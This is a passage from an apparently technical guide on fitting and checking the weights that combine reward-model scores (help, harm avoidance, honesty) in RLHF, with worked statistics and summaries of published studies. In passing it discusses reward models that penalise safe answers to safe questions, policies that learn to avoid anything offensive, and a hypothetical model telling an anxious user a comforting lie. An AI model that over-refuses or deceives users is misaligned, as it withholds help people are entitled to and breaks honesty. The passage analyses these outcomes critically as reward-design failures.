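This approximation assumes a large sample, noiseless scores and independent judgments, so real break-even points will usually be higher. It is rough at 22 judgments, because a logistic regression with three weights and so few choices sometimes has no finite solution. The break-even points also rise when judgments share prompts. With four judgments per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, they become about 42 and 355.

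Still, the calculation explains why the debate lasted so long. The break-even point differs by a factor of eight between two ordinary-looking sets of true weights, and the developer doesn't know beforehand which set is closer to the real one. Failing to fit the weights when they are far from equal is also a worse mistake than fitting them when they are nearly equal. With 50 judgments, the first misorders an extra 6% of pairs and the second an extra 4%, and the first rises to 11% with 200 judgments.

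Most of the misordered pairs are close calls on which people disagree. If the true weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, they would match individual raters' choices on 69% of pairs, and equal weights would match on 66%. A developer who looks only at agreement with raters could easily miss the difference.

### Shrinking the weights towards a target

There is no need to choose between fitted and equal weights, because a mixture usually does better than either. De Rooij and colleagues trace the idea to Darlington, who in 1978 considered multiplying a fitted coefficient b by a factor s between 0 and 1. If the true coefficient is β and the standard error is σ, the expected squared error is

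s²σ² + (1 − s)²β²

The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Their sum is smallest at s = β²/(β² + σ²), which is always below 1, so some shrinkage would always be better than none if the developer knew how much to apply.

The same formula works for shrinkage towards equal weights if β stands for the true departures from the average weight and σ for the errors in estimating them. In the two examples, the best share of the fitted departure to keep would be:

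| Judgments | True weights 1, 0.5, 0.2 | True weights 1, 0.8, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 17% |
| 200 | 86% | 45% |
| 800 | 96% | 77% |

Suppose a fit to 50 judgments gives weights of 1.3, 0.6 and −0.2, which average 0.57. Shrinking each weight 40% of the way toward that average gives 1.01, 0.59 and 0.11. This makes the negative weight positive without a special rule for signs, and it keeps the three weights in the same order.

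Ridge regression carries out this kind of shrinkage during the fit. It subtracts a penalty on squared coefficients from the log-likelihood. Standard software pulls every coefficient towards zero, which is of little use here. If the dimensions are independent and have equal spread, it shrinks all the weights by a similar proportion, and the developer then undoes the change by rescaling them to sum to one. The penalty has to pull towards a useful set of ratios instead:

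1. Before looking at the judgments, choose target weights t. They can be equal weights on standardised scores or stated weights, such as the result of a swing-weighting exercise.
2. For each pair, add one column to the data: the total Σ tₖdₖ, where dₖ is the difference on dimension k.
3. Fit the logistic regression with a penalty of λ Σ γₖ², where γₖ is the coefficient on dₖ. Leave the coefficient c on the new column without a penalty.
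4. The weight for dimension k is c·tₖ + γₖ. Rescale the weights to sum to one.

When λ is zero, this is the ordinary fit. As λ grows, the ratios approach the target, while the judgments still determine the overall size through c. The R package glmnet can exempt one column from the penalty.

De Rooij and colleagues describe an equivalent method for ordinary regression and test it on a questionnaire about how people cope with bad events. They predicted depression from nine subscales using the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of coefficients. Shrinking the weights towards equality gave a cross-validated squared error of 88.45, against 92.16 for shrinking them towards zero. A 4% improvement on one dataset is modest evidence, but the method requires only a change of columns.

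The choice of target matters most when the sample is small. Equal weights are a sensible default if nobody has a considered view. Weights stated by the people responsible are better if they were properly elicited, because the fitted weights then move away from those people's view only as far as the judgments justify. A developer shouldn't choose the target after seeing which one gives a more agreeable answer.

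*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for literature surveys written by AI systems. It scores the outline, content and references of each survey separately, on three to five aspects such as structural coherence. It fits the aspect weights with a Bradley–Terry model, allowing no negative weights and applying a ridge penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. Each component has its own fit in each of ten academic disciplines. Gemini-3-Pro supplied the preferences for fitting, and human experts then checked the resulting rankings, with seven experts for computer science.

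| Component | Pairwise agreement with experts, equal weights | Pairwise agreement with experts, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Content | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| References | 69.3% | 70.2% |

Fitting gained less than one percentage point on any component. The rubric itself mattered far more, as asking the model judge for one holistic score of each outline instead gave 43.9% agreement. Dawes would predict this, though a language model's preferences may also have been a poor guide to what the experts valued. The penalty probably did little. A weight of 1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, while a single judgment to which the fitted model assigns a 50% probability adds 0.69. The penalty probably kept the weights finite, and it pulled them towards zero rather than towards equal weights.

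### Merging or dropping dimensions

Fitting fewer weights reduces the error in those that remain. If two dimensions measure nearly the same thing, the developer can average their standardised scores, fit one weight to the average and divide that weight equally between them. With a correlation of 0.8, the judgments determine the total of the two weights well but barely determine how it is split, so this method estimates only the total.

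The developer should decide whether to merge dimensions based on their scores and what the dimensions mean. Scores are easy to obtain, so the developer can estimate the correlation from thousands of responses without human judgments. Checking it on conflict pairs alone would be misleading because selecting those pairs changes the correlation.

Wainer recommends discarding predictors with small coefficients and little correlation with the outcome. This is good advice for prediction alone, but dropping a dimension is riskier in a reward, because its weight becomes zero and training can give up any amount of that quality for a small gain elsewhere. A small weight on honesty may be what stops the policy from inventing sources. In the three-dimension example, a test at the 5% level would fail to distinguish the true weight of 0.2 from zero in about three quarters of samples of 200 judgments.

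It is therefore safer to drop a dimension only if another covers the same quality or the people responsible agree that it doesn't matter. A dimension that matters but has too few informative pairs needs more pairs, or a stated weight in the meantime.

### A bootstrap over prompts

The standard errors from a logistic regression assume independent judgments and no penalty. A bootstrap needs neither assumption. It treats the collected prompts as a stand-in for all the prompts the developer might have collected, and repeats the study on a computer:

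1. From a set of, say, 50 prompts, draw 50 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn prompt, include all of its judgments together.
3. Repeat the whole fitting procedure on this new set, including any choice of penalty and any sign constraints, then rescale the weights.
4. Do this about a thousand times and record the weights each time.

Resampling individual judgments instead of prompts would treat four opinions about one medication question as if they were about four different questions, which would make the intervals too narrow. If a few raters made most of the judgments, the developer should resample the raters as well.

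The middle 95% of results for each weight forms a rough confidence interval. Developers may often find it easier to use counts of how often each weight came out negative and how often the two largest weights swapped places, along with the share of a large set of unlabelled pairs that changed order. When two dimensions are strongly correlated, weights can change a lot while few pairs change order. If only 3% of pairs change order in a typical repetition, collecting more judgments would improve the ranking very little.

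A bootstrap can't show errors that are the same in every repetition. Heavy shrinkage makes the weights look stable even if they are shrunk toward the wrong target, and if a set of 50 prompts has no medical questions, its resamples won't have any either.

### Cross-validation and how to spoil it

Cross-validation measures how well a fitting procedure predicts judgments it hasn't seen. De Rooij and colleagues credit Mosier with the basic form in 1951, which fits on one half of the data, tests on the other, and then swaps the halves. Today developers more often use five or ten parts, called folds. Cross-validation is the natural way to choose λ, because the formula for the best shrinkage depends on the unknown true weights.

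The folds should contain whole prompts, for the same reason as in the bootstrap. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted rubric weights for judging unfinished attempts by coding agents, using 13,639 pairs of attempts that ended with different results. On 3,410 held-out pairs, agreement with the final results was 72.9% with the fitted weights, compared with 66.4% with weights suggested by a language model.

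The evaluation split the pairs rather than the attempts, so the same attempts appeared in both the training and held-out pairs. The fitted weights could therefore reflect which of those particular attempts had succeeded, which would raise the held-out score. The improvement on new attempts may be much smaller. The comparison also doesn't include equal weights.

Everything that depends on the judgments has to happen inside the folds:

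1. Set aside one fold.
2. On the remaining prompts, run a second round of cross-validation to choose λ, the target weights if there are several candidates, and which dimensions to drop.
3. Fit the weights with those choices on all the remaining prompts.
4. Score the predictions on the fold set aside. Repeat for every fold and average.

If a developer tries 20 settings and reports the best cross-validated score, that score will be too good, because it comes from the setting that was luckiest on the folds used. The same problem arises when choosing the best of several trained models.

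The log-likelihood of the held-out choices is usually the best score because it takes account of how confident each prediction was. Counting correct predictions discards that information. In a set of 200 pairs, equal weights and the true weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 would disagree on about 34. The true weights would match the raters on about 20 of those and equal weights on about 14, but two equally good sets of weights would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time.

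Cross-validation on a few hundred judgments can't reliably pick the best λ. A common precaution is to use the strongest shrinkage whose score is within one standard error of the best. In the depression data, this gave separate weights to catastrophising and positive reappraisal and left the other seven subscales with the same weight.

Random folds also test the weights only on prompts similar to those used to fit them. Lin and colleagues point out that, for prediction in general, a random split within one hospital or period cannot show whether a rule will work in another. If the policy will serve users or topics that the evaluation set barely covers, a developer can get a harder and more realistic test by holding out a whole topic at a time.

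### What happened in machine translation

Engineers building statistical machine translation systems in the 2000s faced a similar task. Their systems ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of scores, such as how well a candidate matched the source sentence and how fluent it was. In 2003 Franz Och introduced minimum error rate training, which chose the weights that gave the best automatic quality score on a development set instead of those that made the reference translations most probable.

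Tuning weights directly on the quality score of the chosen translations ties them to the result people care about, but it makes the search harder. A slight change to a weight usually leaves every chosen translation the same, but occasionally it switches one. The quality score therefore changes in steps and has many local peaks, and where the search ends depends partly on where it starts. In 2011 Clark and colleagues showed that repeated tuning runs on the same data led to different test scores, so a lucky run could look like a better system. They recommended tuning several times and reporting the variation.

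Logistic regression's log-likelihood has a single peak, so repeating the fit on the same data gives the same weights. A direct search for the weights that agree with the most human choices can give different results from run to run, because it can stop at different local peaks. Yao and colleagues start their search from 12 sets of weights to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor one. This doesn't correct for a small sample, because the weights that agree best with 200 judgments may not be the ones that agree best with human choices in general.

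### Noise in the reward scores

So far the scores have been exact and only the human choices have been noisy. Real reward models also make scoring errors, which bias the weights, and collecting more human judgments does not remove this bias.

Suppose the observed difference in honesty equals the true difference plus random error of the same variance. Then only half the variance in the observed difference comes from true differences, so the score's reliability is 0.5. On average, half of an observed one-point advantage is error. Raters therefore respond to it only half as strongly as they would to a true one-point advantage, and the fitted weight is about half the true one. If people value help and honesty equally, and the help score is exact, the fit will make help look about twice as important as honesty.

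Correlation between the scores makes the bias from a noisy score worse, because the fitted weight on the exact score absorbs part of the noisy score's effect. If true help and true honesty have a correlation of 0.6 and only the honesty score is noisy, a linear approximation gives fitted weights of 1.37 for help and 0.39 for honesty. Both true weights are 1, so the ratio of help to honesty is 3.5 instead of 1. Collecting ten times as many judgments would narrow the interval around the wrong ratio without correcting it.

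Cross-validation will not reveal the bias, because the scores of the held-out pairs contain the same errors. De Rooij and colleagues simulated a single predictor with reliabilities from 1 down to 0.5. When its true correlation with the outcome was only 0.2 or 0.25, prediction error hardly changed as reliability fell. They also found that noisier scores need more shrinkage, which reduces the variance of the weights but doesn't restore the true ratio.

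To estimate reliability, a developer can train two reward models for the same dimension on separate halves of the preference data and correlate their score differences. If the models' errors are independent and of similar size, the correlation is the reliability of either model. Errors that both models share, such as scoring confident answers too high, make this estimate too high. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, dividing each fitted weight by the reliability of its score roughly corrects the weight's bias toward zero.

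The uncorrected weights are better for picking among existing responses with these scores, because they discount a score that is often wrong. The corrected weights are closer to how people trade off the qualities themselves, but using them in training puts more optimization pressure on the least accurate score.

The better solution is to make the score more accurate before fitting. Averaging four scores with independent errors would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the fitted weight would rise with it. Yao and colleagues instead make 200 copies of their rubric scores and choose the weights that do best on average across them. In each copy, every score on the five-point scale has a 10% chance of moving down by one and a 10% chance of moving up by one. Averaging across the copies protects against weights that work only for one exact set of scores, but it doesn't recover the exchange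 rate, because the copies add noise to the scores instead of removing it.

The fitted weights depend on how noisy each score is, so they suit only the reward models they were fitted with. If a developer replaces the honesty model with a more accurate one and keeps the old weights, honesty will count for too little. The developer can reuse the human judgments and only needs to score the same responses with the new model and refit the weights.

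## How much the trained model changes with the weights

An error in the weights matters only if it changes the trained model. The same error can have almost no effect in one training run and reverse the model's behaviour in another, depending mainly on how strongly training optimises the reward and how much the reward dimensions conflict.

### The effect of a small change

With a KL penalty, the ideal policy is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted. It gives response y the probability

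π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Suppose the developer slightly raises the weight on dimension k. The exponential grows at a relative rate of rₖ(y)/β, and Z grows at a relative rate of E[rₖ]/β, where E is the average over the policy's own responses to that prompt. Each probability therefore changes at the rate

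π(y) × (rₖ(y) − E[rₖ]) / β

Responses that score above average on dimension k become more likely, and those below average become less likely. To find the effect on the average score for dimension j, we multiply this rate by rⱼ(y) and add over all responses:

change in E[rⱼ] per unit of wₖ = Cov(rⱼ, rₖ) / β

The covariance here is between the scores of the policy's responses to one prompt. Averaging over prompts gives the effect on the whole model.

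Suppose the help and harm-avoidance scores each have variance 1, their correlation is −0.5 and β is 0.1. Raising the help weight by 0.05 raises the average help score by 0.05 × 1/0.1 = 0.5 and changes the average harm-avoidance score by 0.05 × (−0.5)/0.1 = −0.25. If the scores are normally distributed, the average response is now as helpful as a response at the 69th percentile was before.

If the weights have to sum to one, the harm-avoidance weight also falls by 0.05, which adds to both effects. The help score then rises by 0.75 and the harm-avoidance score falls by 0.75. The table gives the rise in the help score, in standard deviations, for other cases.

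| Correlation between the scores | Rise at β = 1 | Rise at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.075 | 0.75 |

Dividing β by ten multiplies the effect by ten, and changing the correlation between scores from 0.5 to −0.5 triples it. How precisely a developer needs to estimate the weights therefore depends on the planned training. In the earlier example with true weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, fitting to 200 judgments gives the middle weight a standard error of about 0.08 after rescaling. If the scores are uncorrelated, an error of that size moves the average score on that dimension by 0.08 standard deviations at β = 1 and by 0.8 at β = 0.1.

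If the scores are normally distributed, their covariances stay the same throughout training, so the formula also gives the total gain over the starting model. Each dimension's total gain is its effective weight divided by β. In the earlier example, where the effective weights were 0.38 for help, 0.22 for harm avoidance and 0.38 for honesty, the ideal policy at β = 0.2 would gain 1.9, 1.1 and 1.9 standard deviations.

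Real scores eventually stop improving. If nearly every response already passes a format check, that score has almost no variance, so a small change in its weight has hardly any effect. Training also stops short of the ideal policy, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the effective β from prompt to prompt. The formula is therefore better for comparing how sensitive different set-ups are than for predicting an exact score.

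Some of the conflict between scores comes from the reward models rather than the qualities themselves. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their small harmlessness-only reward models on XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous. The models scored the right response higher on 99% of the questions that should be refused, but on only 6% of those that should be answered. A harm-avoidance score like this penalises useful answers that carry no risk. This makes its covariance with helpfulness more negative than it should be, so errors in the weights do more damage.

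### When the choice jumps

A tiny change in the weights can also switch training from one kind of policy to another. Suppose a developer can choose among three policies, with average scores for help and harm avoidance of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the help weight is w and the harm-avoidance weight is 1 − w, the policies' weighted totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights select the balanced policy. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes the best policy from the safe but useless one to the useful but dangerous one.

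Mixing policies makes intermediate average scores possible. For example, picking randomly between a (10, 0) policy and a (0, 10) policy for each answer gives an average of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both dimensions. If only the averages matter, a developer loses nothing by not having the (4, 4) policy. But half the answers from the mixture are useless and the other half are dangerous. Someone who would rather give every user a (4, 4) answer doesn't value the scores linearly, so no linear weights can represent that preference.

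The weights alone don't determine the proportions of the mixture either. When the weights are equal, every mixture of the two extreme policies has the same weighted total, and at any other weights one of the extreme policies has a higher total than any mixture.

The KL penalty makes the jump more gradual because the starting model usually already gives a mix of answer styles. Suppose it gives three styles equally often, and these have the same scores as the three policies above. The table shows how often the ideal trained policy would give the useful but dangerous style.

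| Help weight | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 23% | under 0.1% |
| 0.49 | 38% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 46% | 88% |
| 0.55 | 63% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the developer can adjust the mixture gradually, and the balanced style keeps about 15% of the answers. At β = 0.1, the balanced style almost disappears, and changing the help weight by 0.02 takes the dangerous style from 12% to 88% of the answers. The change is this large because, near equal weights, scores of 0 and 10 have a variance of about 25. Under the covariance formula, each hundredth of weight therefore has far more effect than it would with a variance of 1.

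### What happened when researchers varied one ratio

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, on a helpfulness score minus ν times a harm score. They tried ν values of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the starting model on helpfulness and harm.

The seven weight ratios tested cover a factor of 10,000. Ratios of 0.5 and below improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and ratios of 5 and above improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness. Only ratios of 1 and 2 avoided sacrificing one quality for the other, but those models still improved less than one trained with a ratio that adjusted automatically. A developer repeating this would learn more by testing several ratios between 0.5 and 5.

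The high ratios may look worse than they need to. In Dai and colleagues' formula, a ratio of 100 shifts the balance and also enlarges the total reward, which acts like a smaller β. Dividing the total by 1 + ν would separate the two effects.

Gaebler and colleagues varied the helpfulness weight in their constitution-based reward and kept the other weights fixed. They used prompts from a safety dataset, keeping only cases where people had judged the more helpful response less safe. As the weight rose, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS all gave answers that a language model graded as both more helpful and more harmful. The same happened on types of harmful request that the researchers had left out of training.

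The covariance formula predicts this for two conflicting scores. However, the researchers chose prompts where the scores conflict, so raising the helpfulness weight would probably add less harm in ordinary use.

They also varied political lean, by adding weight to conservative arguments and taking the same amount from liberal ones. The models' answers then ranged about as widely in lean as the team found among existing models, but harmfulness changed little. Raising the helpfulness weight made some models more liberal, especially Gemma when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable across the settings, though some models scored lower than before training.

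These results are smooth partly because fine-tuning on the best response from a fixed pool limits how far the reward can push the model. Suppose the help score and a second score are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5, and the response with the highest weighted total is chosen from a pool of 16. Raising the weight on help from 0.5 to 0.55, and lowering the other to 0.45, raises the chosen response's help score by about 0.25 standard deviations on average. Under the ideal policy at β = 0.1, the same change would raise it by 0.75. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how their rewards would behave under stronger optimisation, where the model generates new responses as it learns.

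### An experiment where more weight gave a lower score

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found that giving a dimension more weight could lower the trained model's score on it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Software scored each diagram from 0 to 1 for correct syntax, readability and faithfulness to a reference diagram. The reward weighted these scores either equally or 3:1:1 in favour of one, and invalid diagrams received −1.

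The table shows the results for models that the team had first fine-tuned on example diagrams. The scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

| Model | Emphasis | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama | Syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama | Readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama | Faithfulness | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
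| Qwen | None | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen | Syntax | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen | Readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen | Faithfulness | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

Putting 60% of the weight on syntax cut Llama's syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. It also lowered the other two scores, so the change wasn't a trade-off. On valid diagrams, the equal-weight model would have scored 0.86 on the syntax-heavy reward, against 0.68 for the model trained on it. Rombach and colleagues' training objective has no KL penalty that could justify the worse policy. Training failed to find a better policy that the same model could reach, and the covariance formula doesn't cover such failures.

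Rombach and colleagues suggest the cause was a lack of variation. Training compared only four diagrams per description, and after fine-tuning the four may have had nearly the same syntax score. With most of the reward weight on syntax, the remaining differences in reward would be mostly noise. They also argue that the three scores depend on the same structure, so optimizing for one can damage structure that the others depend on.

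Qwen was easier to steer. Emphasising readability raised the readability score but lowered the syntax score. Emphasising faithfulness, however, slightly lowered faithfulness and raised readability to 0.962. A likely reason is that a model can easily make a diagram more readable by simplifying it, whereas matching an unseen reference is hard.

The experiment doesn't strongly support the team's recommendation to use equal weights by default. It included two separately coded but mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward. Llama's syntax score was 0.926 with one version and 0.869 with the other, a gap as large as the one between equal weights and weights that emphasize readability.

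The results also changed when training started from Llama without the fine-tuning on diagrams. The syntax score was 0.664 with one version of the equal-weight reward, 0.839 with the other, and 0.867 with the reward that emphasised faithfulness. So a collapse can happen with equal weights too. The team trained each configuration once, which isn't enough to tell how much of Llama's collapse was due to the weights.

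### Many small criteria

Some rewards add up many yes-or-no criteria written for a particular prompt. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting to weight them. A language model compares every pair of criteria in both orders, each time choosing the one that matters more for answering the prompt. If the two choices disagree, the pair counts as a tie.

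The method assigns a fixed ratio α each time one criterion beats another and puts the ratios in a matrix. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the best match to the ratios when no set of weights matches them all exactly. For example, if one criterion beats two others that tie with each other and α is 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. When the comparisons are too inconsistent, the language model is given its earlier reasons and repeats the comparisons. This is the analytic hierarchy process with a language model making the comparisons instead of a person, so the weights don't come from human judgments.

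The team measured how often the weighted total picked the preferred response on six benchmarks. The middle column shows results for an existing method that only reduces the weight of overlapping criteria.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Less weight on overlapping criteria | Importance-aware weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
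| RM-Bench Chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise-IF | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Importance-aware weights scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than equal weights. Yang and colleagues chose α and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on new data. However, accuracy changed little with α for values of 2 or more. The gain also depended on which model checked the criteria. On RM-Bench Chat, it fell from 2.9 points to 0.3 when Gemini 3.5 Flash checked them.

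They then used the totals as rewards to train three small Qwen models with GRPO. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares answers with those of a reference model, were as follows.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Importance-aware weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

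The choice of weights affected the smallest model more than training with equal weights did. The results table doesn't show how much results varied between repeated runs, but the direction of the effect was the same for all three models.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found no such benefit from changing how criteria are combined. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. The simplest method picked the preferred response 73.2% of the time with one judge model and 73.0% with another. Reducing the weight of overlapping criteria gave 72.2% and 73.3%, and combining the scores through a hierarchy gave 72.6% and 71.3%.

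### Why the results differ

The two studies of criteria used different baselines. Even the simplest method that Qian and colleagues tested used a language model's ratings of each criterion's importance, from 1 to 5. They found that more elaborate weighting adds little to these ratings, but we can't infer from this how the ratings compare with equal weights.

Both teams tested the same correction for overlapping criteria. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, this correction gained an average of 1.7 points over equal weights, compared with 1.5 for coarse importance levels and 2.6 for the full pairwise method. This suggests that rough but sensible weights capture much of the benefit, which would leave little for Qian and colleagues' refinements to add.

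Correlation and the number of criteria matter as well. Suppose there are k standardised scores and every two of them have correlation ρ. If the weights sum to one, the correlation between the weighted total and the equal-weight total is

√[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)Σwᵢ²)]

If score differences are normally distributed, the share of pairs that change order is the arccosine of this number, divided by π. The table compares equal weights with weights that make a third of the criteria three times as important as the rest.

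| Correlation between criteria | Pairs reordered, 3 criteria | Pairs reordered, 12 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 31% | not possible |
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5% |

Twelve criteria can't all have a correlation of −0.4 with one another, because only a few scores can all conflict strongly at once. When criteria are positively correlated, adding more of them makes the weights matter less, since the total increasingly reflects what the criteria have in common. This may partly explain why Williams's different combining methods gave similar results. Helpfulness and harm avoidance are the opposite case, because there are only two dimensions and they often conflict.

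Yes-or-no criteria also produce ties. Under equal weights, two responses that each meet four of six criteria get the same total, even if one gives the right answer and the other only has better formatting. Unequal weights can separate them. In GRPO, a group in which every response has the same total gives no training signal, so breaking ties could help training, which might explain part of Yang and colleagues' gains. A developer who sums continuous reward-model scores would rarely see exact ties and so would gain little from breaking them.

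A test on fixed pairs can understate how much a change in weights affects training. The test result changes only when the new weights reverse the order of a pair, but a policy's probabilities depend on the size of every reward difference, divided by β. In the example with a correlation of −0.5, moving 0.05 of weight from harm avoidance to help reorders only 5% of pairs, but at β = 0.1 it changes both of the trained policy's average scores by 0.75 standard deviations.

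### Checking the weights before retraining

Training a policy for every plausible set of weights is expensive, but scoring responses is cheap. A developer can therefore find out first which differences in the weights are likely to matter:

1. Set a plausible range for the weights. For fitted weights, use the sets from the bootstrap. For weights chosen by hand, try halving and doubling each exchange rate.
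2. Sample eight responses to each of about 500 prompts from the starting model. If a policy trained on the central weights already exists, sample from that too, because the covariances may have changed during training.
3. Compute the totals under each set of weights. Count how many of the 14,000 pairs change order compared with the central weights, and how often a different response comes out on top.
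4. Break these counts down by topic and read some of the pairs that changed. A change in 2% of all pairs could be a change in 30% of those about medication.
5. Use the covariance formula to estimate how far the average scores would move at the planned β.
6. Retrain only for weights that change a noticeable share of rankings and would move the scores by an amount that matters, starting with the two ends of the range.

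No fixed share of changed pairs counts as small enough in every case. The table shows the effect of raising the help weight from 0.50 and lowering the harm-avoidance weight by the same amount, again with a correlation of −0.5.

| New help weight | Pairs that change order | Rise in help score, β = 1 | Rise in help score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 2% | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.55 | 5% | 0.08 | 0.75 |
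| 0.65 | 15% | 0.23 | 2.25 |

At β = 1, even the largest of these changes may not justify another training run. At β = 0.1, the smallest one might.

If the developer already has a trained policy, its responses can give a better estimate than the formula. The developer weights each response by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the response's total reward under the new reward weights minus its total under the old ones, and rescales the response weights to sum to one for each prompt. The weighted average of the responses' scores then estimates the average scores of the ideal policy for the new reward.

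This works only for small changes. In the example with β = 0.1, if the help weight moves from 0.50 to 0.55, eight responses carry about as much information as four. If it moves to 0.65, a thousand responses carry about as much information as one, because the new policy would mostly give answers that the old one almost never gives. The developer then has to retrain to see those answers.

When retraining, it is worth running the central weights twice with different random seeds, because two runs with identical rewards in the process-diagram experiment differed by as much as some runs with different weights. The developer has evidence that the choice of weights within the range matters only if the policies at its two ends differ by clearly more than the two central runs do.

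## When a constraint or condition should replace a weight

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one dimension can always make up for a loss on another, at a fixed rate. The three-policy example showed that some preferences fit no set of linear weights. Severe harms and deliberate falsehoods are even harder to handle with weights, because many people would not accept them in exchange for any gain on another dimension.

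### Severe harms and deliberate falsehoods

Suppose a response gives workable instructions for poisoning someone. A large enough weight on harm avoidance would ensure that helpfulness never outweighs that harm, but it could penalize much milder harms just as heavily. A Bradley–Terry harm score measures how consistently raters judge one response more harmful than another, not how much more harmful it is. If 95% of raters call the poisoning instructions more harmful than a refusal, the two scores differ by about 3. If, on another prompt, 95% call a tactless joke more harmful than a polite reply, those scores also differ by about 3. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so they never compare the poisoning instructions with the joke.

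To rule out the poisoning instructions, the weight on harm avoidance has to be more than twice the weight on help. The penalty for the tactless joke then also exceeds the whole range of the weighted help score, so the policy learns to avoid anything that might offend.

Suppose an anxious user asks whether a lump could be cancer. The policy gives the correct odds when asked neutrally, but tells this user that the lump is certainly harmless. This answer may score well on helpfulness, and a weighted sum lets that gain offset the lie at a constant rate. Even someone who would accept an occasional kind lie has a reason to doubt that the rate should be constant. Users value reassurance because they can rely on it, so frequent lies make true answers less valuable too. A score for one response can't show how common such lies are.

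The best argument for a finite rate is that developers can't avoid accepting some risk of severe harm in exchange for benefits. Any answer about medication has some chance of causing serious harm, and so does refusing to answer. A developer who accepted no chance of severe harm, whatever the benefit, would have to train a model that says almost nothing.

One reason to limit harm rather than weight it is that training exploits errors in the scores. With a finite weight on harm, an inflated help score can outweigh real harm. A limit blocks the harm however high the help score goes, though it doesn't protect against errors in the harm score itself. Another reason is that the person harmed is often not the person helped, as in the poisoning case.

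A limit also implies a trade-off between help and harm. A developer who allows harmful answers to 1% of risky prompts, when 0.5% was achievable, has decided that the extra help is worth the extra harm, and we can calculate the exchange rate this implies. A weight fixes that rate and lets the amount of harm depend on the training run, while a limit does the opposite.

### How a constraint sets the weight

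Dai and colleagues started from a limit on every response: its harm score must not exceed zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they limited the average instead. The problem then is to maximise average help, minus the KL penalty, while keeping average harm at or below a threshold t. The Lagrangian turns this into a single objective:

average help − λ × (average harm − t) − β × KL

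Here λ, the multiplier, is never negative. Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

1. Start with a value of λ, such as zero.
2. Train the policy for a while on help − λ × harm.
3. Measure the average harm of its new responses.
4. Add η × (average harm − t) to λ, where η is a step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
5. Repeat until harm stays at the limit, or below it with λ at zero.

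The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. For example, suppose the help and harm scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and each has variance 1 and a starting average of zero. Average harm may not rise above its starting value. With β = 1 and η = 0.5, the ideal policies are as follows.

| Round | λ | Average harm | Average help |
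|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Final | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |

Fixed weights of 1 on help and 0.5 on harm avoidance would have produced the same final policy. So the multiplier is a weight learned in training. Its final value also shows the tradeoff at that point, where allowing slightly more harm would raise the rest of the objective by 0.5 per unit of harm.

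The final multiplier is specific to one training run. Suppose the limit requires average harm to fall by one standard deviation. The multiplier is then 1.5 at β = 1 but only 0.6 at β = 0.1, because stronger optimisation needs a smaller penalty to achieve the same reduction. Copying 1.5 into the β = 0.1 run as a fixed weight would lower harm by ten standard deviations and cut the gain in help from 7 to 2.5.

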